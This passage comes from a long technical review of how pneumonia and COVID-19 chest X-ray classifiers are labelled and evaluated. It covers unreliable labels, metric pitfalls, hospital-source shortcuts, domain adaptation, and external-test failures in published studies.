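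With 11 cases, finding or missing one changes sensitivity by nine percentage points. A classifier that found eight would have a sensitivity of 73%, with a confidence interval of 43% to 90%. Accuracy is even less informative, because answering "no pneumonia" for every image would give 97.8%, higher than the three other radiologists' average of 95%.

F1 avoids rewarding that fixed answer, but it is low for almost any reader when the disease is rare. Suppose that a reader has a probability p of agreeing with the majority on any image, and that a share m of the images is positive. Elangovan and colleagues show that the expected accuracy is p and the expected F1 is

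2mp / (2mp + 1 − p).

If p is 0.9 and half the images are positive, the expected F1 is 0.90. If only 1% are positive, it falls to 0.15, although the reader is just as good. For pneumonia in CheXpert, the researchers calculated an expected F1 of 0.29 over all 500 images, close to the 0.27 that the radiologists achieved.

Overall, Gemini 3 Preview's F1 was almost the same as the radiologists'. In the table, the model scored much higher than they did on the disputed images and much lower on the unanimous ones, but these groups had only eight and two cases of pneumonia respectively, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The results for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers are more reliable because about half of the images show one. For devices, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 on the unanimous images and the model 0.76. On the images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists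 scored 0.72 and the model 0.75, so a test made up mostly of disputed images would have hidden a large difference in ability.

If the radiologists scored poorly, that is a good reason to distrust a claim of "radiologist-level" performance. But the calculation treats the majority opinion as the truth, and five radiologists can agree about an opacity and still be wrong about its cause. Images that all the radiologists agreed on are also likely to be the obvious cases, so a high score on them may overstate how well a classifier would detect early or subtle disease.

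Adding cases to a test set can make its labels less reliable. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) used an earlier CheXpert test set with only eight pneumonia images, so they added 92 more from the rest of the collection. The extra cases allowed a much more precise estimate, but software had labeled them, and the radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's audit accepted only 35% and 15% of such pneumonia labels.

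### A stricter diagnosis in Hainan

Doctors can also base the label on more than the image. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, collected X-rays of children aged up to 14 from a hospital in Hainan, southern China. They included pneumonia cases only if tests for the microbe, together with the imaging and the clinical diagnosis, had established whether the infection was bacterial or viral. The collection has 2,301 normal images, 575 of bacterial pneumonia and 224 of viral pneumonia. They note that it is unclear whether the physicians who labelled the Kermany collection used any clinical criteria besides the image.

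The researchers ran the same experiment on both collections, using four common networks to classify each X-ray as normal, bacterial or viral. The table shows the published F1 scores averaged over the four networks.

| Class | Kermany collection | Hainan collection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Viral pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Average of the three classes | 0.83 | 0.64 |

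For individual networks, the average F1 was 0.17 to 0.19 lower on the Hainan images. Almost all of the drop was in the scores for the two types of pneumonia, while the score for normal images barely changed. The study therefore gives little reason to think that stricter labels make it harder to tell pneumonia from normal, which is the task in PneumoniaMNIST.

The stricter diagnosis may not be the main cause of the drop. Yao and colleagues kept images regardless of quality, including some in which an adult's hand holds the child still. The children's ages varied more, and there were far fewer pneumonia images to train on. F1 also falls when a condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Viral pneumonia makes up 24% of the official test split of the Kermany collection but 7% of the Hainan images. A classifier with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity for viral pneumonia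 would have an F1 of 0.69 at the higher share and 0.46 at the lower one.

Four radiologists also read about half of the Hainan test images. In the table of their results, the precision and recall (sensitivity) columns appear to be swapped. Every figure in the "precision" column corresponds to a whole number of images divided by the total in that class (229 normal, 64 bacterial or 20 viral). Recall is calculated this way, whereas the denominator for precision is the number of times the radiologist gave that answer.

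| Class | Published recall | Sensitivity after correcting the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81% to 95% | 79% to 99% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 49% to 71% | 16% to 58% |
| Viral pneumonia | 9% to 21% | 20% to 40% |

In their chatbot trial, Gillette and colleagues cited figures for radiologists that match the published recall column but omit the 9%. After the correction, the radiologists look better at recognising viral pneumonia and worse at recognising bacterial pneumonia. The chatbots still scored far lower than the radiologists on normal images.

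Yao and colleagues also report that their own model, which combined X-rays with blood tests, outperformed all four radiologists. But they had no blood results for the healthy children, so they generated random values within the normal range. The model could therefore recognise many healthy children from invented data, and its F1 of 0.998 for normal images does not show how well it would work in a hospital. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the radiologists saw the blood results.

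### Better labels and what they cost

Having a panel of radiologists read each image and settle their disagreements reduces the effect of individual judgement. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* argues for such labels because both software and single readers can introduce errors. The main drawback is the time it takes radiologists. In the Stanford group's later test, radiologists took an average of four hours to read 420 images, or about 34 seconds each. At that speed, reading each of the 30,000 RSNA images three times would take about 860 hours, not counting time to draw boxes or discuss disagreements.

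Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of images and the share that are positive. This takes little extra work if several radiologists have already read each image, but it divides a small test set into smaller groups. Two unanimous cases of pneumonia are too few for a reliable score. At the rate in CheXpert, finding 100 would take about 25,000 images and 125,000 readings. Researchers could reduce this by choosing images that are likely to show pneumonia, but pneumonia would then be unrealistically common in the test set.

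Laboratory tests can provide information that no number of radiologists could get from the image. They are essential for a classifier meant to distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia. But requiring a confirmed microbe excludes patients whose tests found none. Five years of records in Hainan produced 799 pneumonia images, compared with 4,273 in the Kermany collection. Healthy children often have no test results, which led to the invented blood values.

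For collections too large to relabel, Rafferty and Rajan suggest having experts check a representative sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. They also recommend keeping "uncertain" as a separate label, because forcing a report that says "cannot exclude pneumonia" into a yes or a no discards what the radiologist meant. Researchers do not yet agree on how to train or score a classifier with such labels.

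## Classifiers that recognised the hospital

Even with correct labels, a classifier can score well by detecting where an X-ray comes from, if the test combines hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CheXNet-type networks on X-rays from two hospital systems and also tested them on X-rays from a third. The best score came from a test that combined the first two systems, and much of that score depended on the difference in their pneumonia rates.

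### Three hospital systems

The researchers used 158,323 frontal X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a patient network at Indiana University. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

Part of this gap reflects how ill the patients were. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai also had a looser labelling rule than the other two sites, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

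Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai data by patient and reserved all the Indiana images for external tests of pneumonia detection. The table compares each network's AUROC on new patients from its own training sites with its AUROC elsewhere.

| Trained on | AUROC inside | External test | AUROC outside | p-value |
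|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | below 0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 0.58 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | below 0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 0.27 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 0.001 |

Performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The other two are weak evidence that performance held up, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The NIH network's confidence interval at Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so a substantial drop could have gone undetected.

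The network trained on both sites had the largest drop but also the highest AUROC in Indiana. Combining the hospitals may therefore have helped it on new patients, although the intervals for the three networks overlap widely. The 0.931 was misleading because the network performed far worse than that in Indiana.

### Why knowing the hospital raises the score

When the researchers tested the same network on images from each training site separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score was higher than both because AUROC compares every image with pneumonia to every image without it, including images from the other hospital.

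Suppose we pick one pneumonia image and one image without pneumonia at random from the combined collection. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others come from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image would then do as follows:

- In 73% of pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly.
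- In 2% of pairs, the origins are reversed and the rule is wrong.
- In 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule gives a tie, which counts as half.

The AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, although the rule ignores the lungs. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the real test images and got 0.861.

Their published figures also allow an estimate of how the network reached 0.931. It correctly ranked roughly 79% of pairs from the same hospital, where knowing the hospital cannot help. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked about 98% of pairs from different hospitals, which is about what ranking by hospital alone would achieve.

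A combined test can inflate the AUROC of even a network that could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.862 on the combined test, compared with 0.802 on Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. It probably gave Mount Sinai images higher scores because they showed more disease in general. For example, the labels recorded fluid around the lungs in 46% of Mount Sinai images, compared with 12% of NIH images.

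The effect on false alarms was also large. To imitate screening, Zech and colleagues chose a threshold for each test set that caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases. For the network trained on both sites, specificity was 71% on the combined test but 45% on Mount Sinai images and 23% on NIH images. NIH contributed less than a tenth of the pneumonia cases, so a combined threshold could meet the 95% target while missing more than half of the NIH cases. In Indiana, the network caught 38 of the 39 cases but flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of its alarms were correct.

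### Tokens, scanners and portable X-rays

The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital system each X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images.

One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Its design differed between hospitals. But cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The other clues could come from the scanner, the exposure, or the software that processed and compressed the images.

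Another network identified the department within Mount Sinai, correctly classifying all 6,254 portable test images as coming from inpatient wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a classifier could also use the department to help predict pneumonia. The researchers found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air shown as white. A hospital that trains a classifier only for its own use can therefore have the same problem.

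Portable X-rays create a shortcut that an external test may not expose. Zech's blog post on the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. In several, the word "PORTABLE" printed on the image raised the predicted risk. In one case, the network gave an X-ray a higher pneumonia score than 97.5% of the collection, yet the most suspicious parts of the right lung lowered the score and the lower edges of the frame raised it. The heatmaps are better treated as illustrations than as measurements, because they are coarse and Zech and colleagues call such methods inexact.

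Hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for patients too ill to get out of bed. A network that associates these scanners with pneumonia could therefore keep a respectable score at a new hospital. It would still be of little use to the doctor, who already knows the patient is very ill and ordered the X-ray to see the condition of the lungs.

### Changing the pneumonia rate on purpose

The three hospital systems differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. The column for ranking by hospital alone is calculated from the two hospitals' pneumonia rates in each group.

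| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, inside | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network performed about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the rates diverged, its score at the training hospitals rose, regardless of which one had more pneumonia. The kind of images and the total number of cases stayed the same, so this is the study's strongest evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict disease.

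The outside scores fell as the rates diverged, which suggests that relying on the hospital made the networks worse at reading lungs. This conclusion is less certain because the published tests compare each network's inside score with its own outside score but don't compare the outside scores with one another, and all the outside scores depend on the same 39 cases.

### Adding a second hospital's images

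When a classifier performs poorly at new hospitals, researchers often respond by training on data from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this approach on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, a large collection from a hospital in Spain. They trained networks on one collection, then on that collection plus a second, and tested both versions on both hospitals. They made 108 comparisons, covering nine labels for each of 12 ordered pairs of collections.

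They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images: patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test images came from the same two hospitals.

If hospital A has more pneumonia than hospital B, a network that guesses from the hospital will tend to be right about patients with pneumonia at A and patients without it at B, and wrong about the rest. In 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell, accuracy had risen for the patients whom this guess would get right and fallen for those whom it would get wrong. A network that had only become better or worse at reading X-rays would be unlikely to show this pattern so often.

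Adding data from the second hospital rarely improved pneumonia detection and often made it worse, but it almost always made an enlarged heart easier to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a network gains more from recognising the hospital. The typical worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia, compared with 36% for an enlarged heart.

These results do not contradict the high Indiana score of Zech's combined network. AUROC measures how well a network ranks images, while worst-group accuracy also depends on the threshold for calling an image positive. A network trained mostly on images without pneumonia may rarely score an image above that threshold, which could explain some of the losses. Compton and colleagues also tried equalising the disease rates between hospitals, which usually helped but did not always make training data from two hospitals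 better than data from one.

### Naming the dataset

A classifier can recognise the hospital from a very small part of the image. Compton and colleagues trained a network on squares of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of the X-ray. It distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, and identified the exact collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

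A simple classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features inside networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from the training data. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy in detecting the disease. This shows that the networks had access to information about the hospital, but not that every diagnosis depended on it.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested what in an X-ray identifies the collection it came from. They took 100,000 X-rays from each of the same four collections, saved them in one format and size, and put all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. They then removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a network to identify the collection. The table gives the F1 scores, as percentages, for ResNet50, the best of the three networks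 they tried.

| What the network received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, with the upper corners covered | 99.3 |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 99.0 |
| Area around the lungs, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Area around the lungs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.7 |
| Outlines of the organs and bones | 88.6 |
| Area around the lungs, with all pixels shuffled | 62.5 |

The near-perfect score on lungs and heart alone rules out printed text and metal tokens as the main explanation. Shuffling the patches destroyed the anatomy but kept the fine texture within each patch, and it barely lowered the score. Shuffling every pixel also removed the texture, leaving only the overall mix of bright and dark, and the score dropped sharply but stayed well above chance.

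Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture show which collection an X-ray came from, which fits their results. Their further conclusion that anatomy is largely irrelevant is too strong. A network that received only outlines still scored 88.6, so the shapes must also differ between collections. For example, each lung filled on average more than 16% of the frame in PadChest and less than 14% in the other three. That could reflect the patients' bodies, their position or how the hospital framed the picture.

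The score at 32 × 32 pixels shows that shrinking an X-ray this far does not necessarily remove traces of how a hospital took or processed it. This is relevant to PneumoniaMNIST, whose images are only slightly smaller, at 28 × 28 pixels, although all of its X-rays come from one hospital, so there is no second hospital to recognise.

A shuffled image can also carry information that predicts disease at only one hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained a network to detect five chest findings, not including pneumonia, from MIMIC-CXR images with their pixels shuffled. Its AUROC was 0.63 on other shuffled MIMIC-CXR images but 0.50, no better than chance, on shuffled images from CheXpert. Brightness, which shuffling preserves, could in principle reflect disease because fluid makes the chest paler, but the pattern this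 network learned did not help it detect the findings at the other hospital.

The source of an X-ray still influences large pretrained models. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each treated as most similar to a given one. On average, two models shared fewer than one in ten of these closest matches. Their agreement depended more on the source collection and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. When two radiologists chose which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, none of the models matched their choices significantly more often than chance.

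### The 2025 comparison of four collections

Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which of the same four collections an X-ray came from, and it reached an F1 of 0.993. They then tested how well diagnostic networks trained on one collection worked on the others. They trained seven types of network on each collection and tested every one on all four, using only X-rays taken from back to front so that the angle could not explain the differences in performance.

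The table shows AUROCs for DenseNet-161, averaged over six categories, including pneumonia and "no finding". In three of the four cases, the model scored highest on the collection it was trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
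| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

The average score was 0.90 on X-rays from the collection used for training and 0.61 on X-rays from other collections. No type of network was consistently robust, and performance depended more on which collections were used for training and testing than on the network's design.

Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. A ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.664 on MIMIC-CXR, so it could still rank the images to some extent. But with thresholds chosen on ChestX-ray14, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%, so it flagged almost every image. These figures come from the paper's results table; the paper's text swaps the sensitivity and specificity.

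The drop in AUROC in the table above is much larger than in other work on the same images. When Ong Ly and colleagues moved a network from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73, whereas in the table it fell from 0.879 to 0.501. The two groups tested different findings, but the same software had labelled both collections, so different labelling rules are unlikely to explain a fall to chance level. Rafferty and Rajan had far fewer images after filtering, between 14,180 and 35,892 per collection, and this or some other detail of their preparation may have made their networks generalise unusually poorly. Their results are good evidence that performance drops when a network is moved to another hospital, but the size of the drop may not be typical.

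The patients also differed in age. People over 65 made up 63% of the PadChest group but 12% of the ChestX-ray14 group. Age affected performance within a single collection too. On CheXpert, DenseNet-161 had an AUROC of 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.597 for those under 40, so a network can score well on an internal test and still do little better than chance for one group of patients.

### Training a network to ignore the source

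Domain adaptation is one remedy for a network that performs worse because it relies on features of one collection. It trains the network on features that two collections share. Hossain and colleagues tested it on all twenty pairings of their five pneumonia collections. In each pairing, the network learned from labelled images in one collection, the source, and classified images from another, the target. It could also train on target images without their labels.

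The researchers used a domain-adversarial neural network, which has three parts. A feature extractor turns each X-ray into 512 numbers. A label predictor uses those numbers to classify the X-ray as pneumonia or normal. It learns only from the source images, whose labels are available. A domain discriminator uses the same numbers to predict which collection the X-ray came from.

The discriminator learns to recognise the collection, while the feature extractor learns to make this as hard as possible. A step called gradient reversal achieves both in one round of training. The discriminator's weights change in the direction that reduces its errors, but when the correction reaches the feature extractor, the program flips its sign. The feature extractor therefore minimises

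L(label) − λ L(domain),

where L(label) is the error in predicting pneumonia and L(domain) is the error in naming the collection. The number λ sets how strongly the second aim counts. It starts at 0, so that the network can first learn something about pneumonia, and rises to about 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

Domain adaptation raised the mean AUROC from 0.830 to 0.866. The real improvement is probably smaller, because Hossain and colleagues reported each adapted network's best score on the target's test images. A clinic without labels would not know when to stop training to get that score. They also trained from a single random starting point, so the results do not show how much the scores vary by chance.

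Both means are well above the outside scores in Rafferty and Rajan's comparison, and direct transfer did slightly better than any of Zech's networks did in Indiana. One likely reason is that the task was easier. Hossain and colleagues kept only pneumonia and normal images, while Zech and colleagues had to separate pneumonia from everything else, including other lung diseases that can look similar.

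### Easy to test on, poor to learn from

Hossain and colleagues wanted to predict which transfers would work before training any networks. They passed each collection through an existing X-ray network and measured how clearly the network's features separated the collection's two classes. For each image, they took the average distance a to images of the same class and the average distance b to images of the other class. The image's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so an image with a = 10 and b = 12 scores 2/12, or about 0.17. The collection's silhouette score is the average over all its images. A score near 0 means the classes overlap almost completely.

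| Collection | Patients | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Kermany | Children, Guangzhou | 0.154 |
| NIH-RSNA | Adults, United States | 0.127 |
| PadChest | Adults, Spain | 0.067 |
| CheXpert | Adults, United States | 0.033 |
| Projahnmo Research Foundation | Children, rural Bangladesh | 0.009 |

Collections with clearer classes were easier targets for adaptation. Of the five collections, the NIH-RSNA images had the highest mean AUROC after adaptation, at 0.968, followed by the Kermany collection. The images from rural Bangladesh had the lowest, at 0.762. They came from children who all had suspected pneumonia, so even those with normal X-rays were probably ill. The Kermany collection, by contrast, excluded poor scans.

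The Kermany collection was the worst source of training data. Networks trained on it averaged 0.816 on the other four collections, compared with 0.893 for networks trained on CheXpert, the best source. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a network can separate the Kermany classes using a few narrow features that do not work elsewhere, whereas overlapping classes force it to learn more. This explanation fits their training records, in which accuracy on the two collections with the clearest classes started at about 90% to 95% and levelled off within a few rounds of training. The Kermany training images also contain the file shortcut from the 2026 audit, and traces of it in the pixels could be one such narrow feature.

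However, part of the difference between sources comes from how the averages are calculated. No collection is tested on itself, so the Kermany average leaves out an easy target and the Bangladesh average leaves out the hardest one. Based on the published target scores, if all five collections were equally good to learn from, NIH-RSNA would still average only about 0.84 as a source and the Bangladesh collection about 0.89. Kermany would average slightly more than NIH-RSNA. Its actual average of 0.816 is lower, so it does seem to be a poor source, though not as poor as its 0.077 gap to CheXpert suggests.

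The same problem affects another of their findings. In all ten pairs of collections, adapting to the collection with clearer classes worked better than adapting in the opposite direction. Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that the source matters as well as the target. But the pattern would also appear if only the target's difficulty mattered, because the collection with clearer classes is usually the easier test.

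Chance is also hard to rule out with only five collections. Hossain and colleagues calculated their p-values by reassigning the silhouette scores to the collections in all 120 possible ways, so no p-value could be lower than 1/120, or about 0.008. Correcting for the number of relationships they tested would have required a value below 0.002, which no result could have reached. They describe the work as exploratory. Without adaptation, the link between clear classes and poor sources was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

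## COVID-19 detectors and other datasets that took each class from a different source

In Zech and colleagues' combined test, ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, because pneumonia was far more common in one hospital system than in the other. In some datasets, all the X-rays of sick patients come from one source and all the X-rays of healthy patients from another. Ranking by source then gives an AUROC of 1.00, so a network can get a perfect score without learning anything about disease. Researchers trained many of the COVID-19 detectors of 2020 and 2021 on such datasets.

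### Children with pneumonia and healthy adults

Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, deliberately built a dataset that took each class from a different source. They combined 3,883 X-rays of children with pneumonia from the Kermany collection with 8,851 normal X-rays of adults from the RSNA contest. The catalogue entry for the mixed set, *Batch x-ray* (2022), warns that the class depends on both the source and the patient's age group.

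On test images from the mixed set, their network had a sensitivity of 99.5% and an F1 score of 98.7%. The researchers then tested it on normal X-rays of children from the Kermany collection, which was not in its training data, and it classified 3.86% of them correctly. If they used all 1,349 normal images they list, the network misclassified about 1,297 as diseased.

A sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 3.86% give a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the children's images, barely above chance. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so the network may still have given sick children somewhat higher scores than healthy ones. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for this test, which would help show whether it did.

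Maleki and colleagues also estimated how much each pixel of one healthy child's X-ray had contributed to the wrong answer. The network had relied on the anatomy and position of the body, which differ between children and adults. But one image is only an illustration, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of age from that of other differences between the two sources. A network that relied on how the Guangzhou hospital processes its images would have failed in the same way. Testing the network on X-rays of healthy children from another hospital would help distinguish these explanations.

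### How the COVID-19 datasets came about

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were publicly available. Researchers collected what they could from public repositories and paired these images with older collections of pneumonia and normal X-rays. The advantage of the older images was that they could not show COVID-19, because they were taken before the virus appeared. But the pairing meant that the two classes came from different hospitals, machines and years.

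*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) points out that some of the COVID-19 images came from PDF files of journal articles, so their quality and processing differed from those of ordinary hospital images. It also lists 12 papers that took pneumonia or normal images from a collection of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A network could do well on such a dataset by measuring the size of the rib cage.

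Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed papers and preprints that had appeared by 3 October 2020 on models that used X-rays or CT scans to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. Their search found 2,212 papers. They screened the full text of 415, found 319 eligible and kept 61 that described their methods well enough for others to reproduce the work. The published abstract, reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2021), gives the final number as 62. In both versions, the reviewers judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

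Sixteen of the 61 papers used the Kermany pneumonia images as a comparison group, often without mentioning that the patients were young children. Only 22 of the 61 diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays, so most of those probably used the Kermany images. Many of the 22 used ResNet or DenseNet and reported accuracies of 88% to 99%. Roberts and colleagues warn that a model trained on adults with COVID-19 and children with other pneumonia may only be distinguishing adults from children.

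Only thirteen papers reported an external test, and one of those tests was not external because its dataset contained both of the collections used to train the model. The reviewers call datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name "Frankenstein datasets". A researcher who combines several of them can easily put copies of the same X-ray in both the training and test sets without noticing.

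Roberts and colleagues did not examine most of the models closely enough to know whether they worked. They excluded 258 of the 319 papers, including several from leading journals, for poor documentation, and they say that exclusion was not a judgement on a model's quality. Their verdict also covers only the first nine months or so of research. Still, 54 of the 61 better-documented papers they kept had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, such as the choice of patients or the analysis.

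One of their recommendations is to run a COVID-19 detector on X-rays from before the pandemic, where every positive result must be a false alarm. This test is inexpensive and would expose many of these failures. It works best with images from a source that the network did not train on, because the network may have learned to recognise images from a familiar source as negative.

### Side markers and the position of the patient

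In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington investigated what COVID-19 detectors had learned. They trained networks on a dataset built like those in existing papers, with all the COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another. They then tested the networks on images held out from that dataset and on a separate dataset that stood in for a new hospital system. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the audit covered hundreds of models.

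The networks did very well on images from the original dataset, but the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that accuracy "fell by half" on the outside data. The article does not specify the measure. If the AUROC started at 1.00, halving it would give 0.50, which is no better than guessing, but halving only its margin over guessing would give 0.75.

The researchers used saliency maps, a type of heatmap, and generative adversarial networks to find out which features the classification networks used. A generative adversarial network can redraw an X-ray from one class to resemble the other, and the changes it makes show what distinguishes the classes. According to a summary by Ben Ahmed and colleagues, the classification networks classified most images from regions outside the lungs. The clues included the patient's position and printed or metal markers.

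Markers and patient position can both be linked to COVID-19 in a particular dataset, though neither is a sign of the disease. Markers can identify the source of an image, as they did in Zech and colleagues' data. Position can also reflect how ill a patient is. Roberts and colleagues note that staff often X-ray immobile patients from front to back instead of the standard back to front. If the COVID-19 images mostly show severely ill inpatients, the view alone will predict the class. The view, like the use of portable scanners, could also predict the class at other hospitals.

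Janizek told Diagnostic Imaging that a system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when researchers look at many. This is a reason to distrust papers that support a detector with a few hand-picked heatmaps highlighting the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues call taking each class from a different source "worst-case confounding". Methods that reduce a network's reliance on the source can help when the link between source and disease is partial, but they fail when it is perfect. For example, disease rates can't be equalised across sources when each source contains only one class.

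The gradient reversal described earlier fails for a similar reason. With that method, the feature extractor minimises L(label) − λ L(domain), the error in predicting the disease minus λ times the error in naming the source. If all the sick images come from one source and all the healthy ones from the other, the two predictions are the same. When the label predictor and the domain discriminator are equally accurate, their errors are equal too, and the expression becomes

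(1 − λ) L(label).

As λ approaches 1, predicting the disease contributes almost nothing to the network's training objective. Hiding the source would also hide the diagnosis, and nothing in the training images would let the network learn to separate the two.

The team tried a second training dataset whose positive and negative images came from similar sources. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the results were much the same, so using similar sources did not remove the problem.

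### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

To avoid the most obvious mistakes, Ben Ahmed and colleagues left out children's X-rays and images from journal articles, used only frontal views, and cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs. Their 655 COVID-19 images came from Spain, Germany and Arkansas. The 1,069 images of other kinds of pneumonia came from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest.

The researchers first trained and tested networks on a mix of all the sources, as earlier papers had done, and the networks scored highly. They then trained a ResNet-50 with just one source for each class and tested it on new images from those sources and on images from sources it had not seen in training.

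| COVID-19 images for training | Other pneumonia images for training | AUROC, familiar sources | AUROC, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | ChestX-ray14, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | PadChest, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score in the first row is a warning sign. Ben Ahmed and colleagues note that radiologists do not routinely or accurately diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone, so any program is unlikely to separate it perfectly from other pneumonia by the state of the lungs. Most of the network was also frozen, so training could change only about 184,000 weights.

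An AUROC of 0.38 means that the network gave the higher COVID-19 score to the wrong image in 62% of pairs containing one image with COVID-19 and one without. A network that had learned nothing would be wrong in half of them. A network that relies on a shortcut can do worse than that if the shortcut's link to COVID-19 is reversed in the new data. For example, if the German images were darker than the American ones, the network might have learned to treat dark images as COVID-19. It would then rank most pairs wrongly in any dataset where the COVID-19 images were lighter.

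In the second row, both classes came from the same regional health system, and the same team prepared the images. The network did slightly worse on familiar sources and better on unfamiliar ones than in the first row, as expected if the shortcut was weaker. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it may have learned some real signs of disease. This is plausible, but the unfamiliar sources differed between the rows, so the second test may have been easier. The Spanish pneumonia images also predate the pandemic, and the hospitals could have changed their machines or settings before the COVID-19 images were taken.

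The network trained on Spanish images correctly classified 88% of the Arkansas images, compared with 68% for the one trained on German and American images. All the Arkansas patients had COVID-19, so these figures are sensitivities, and a network that labeled almost every image as COVID-19 would score higher.

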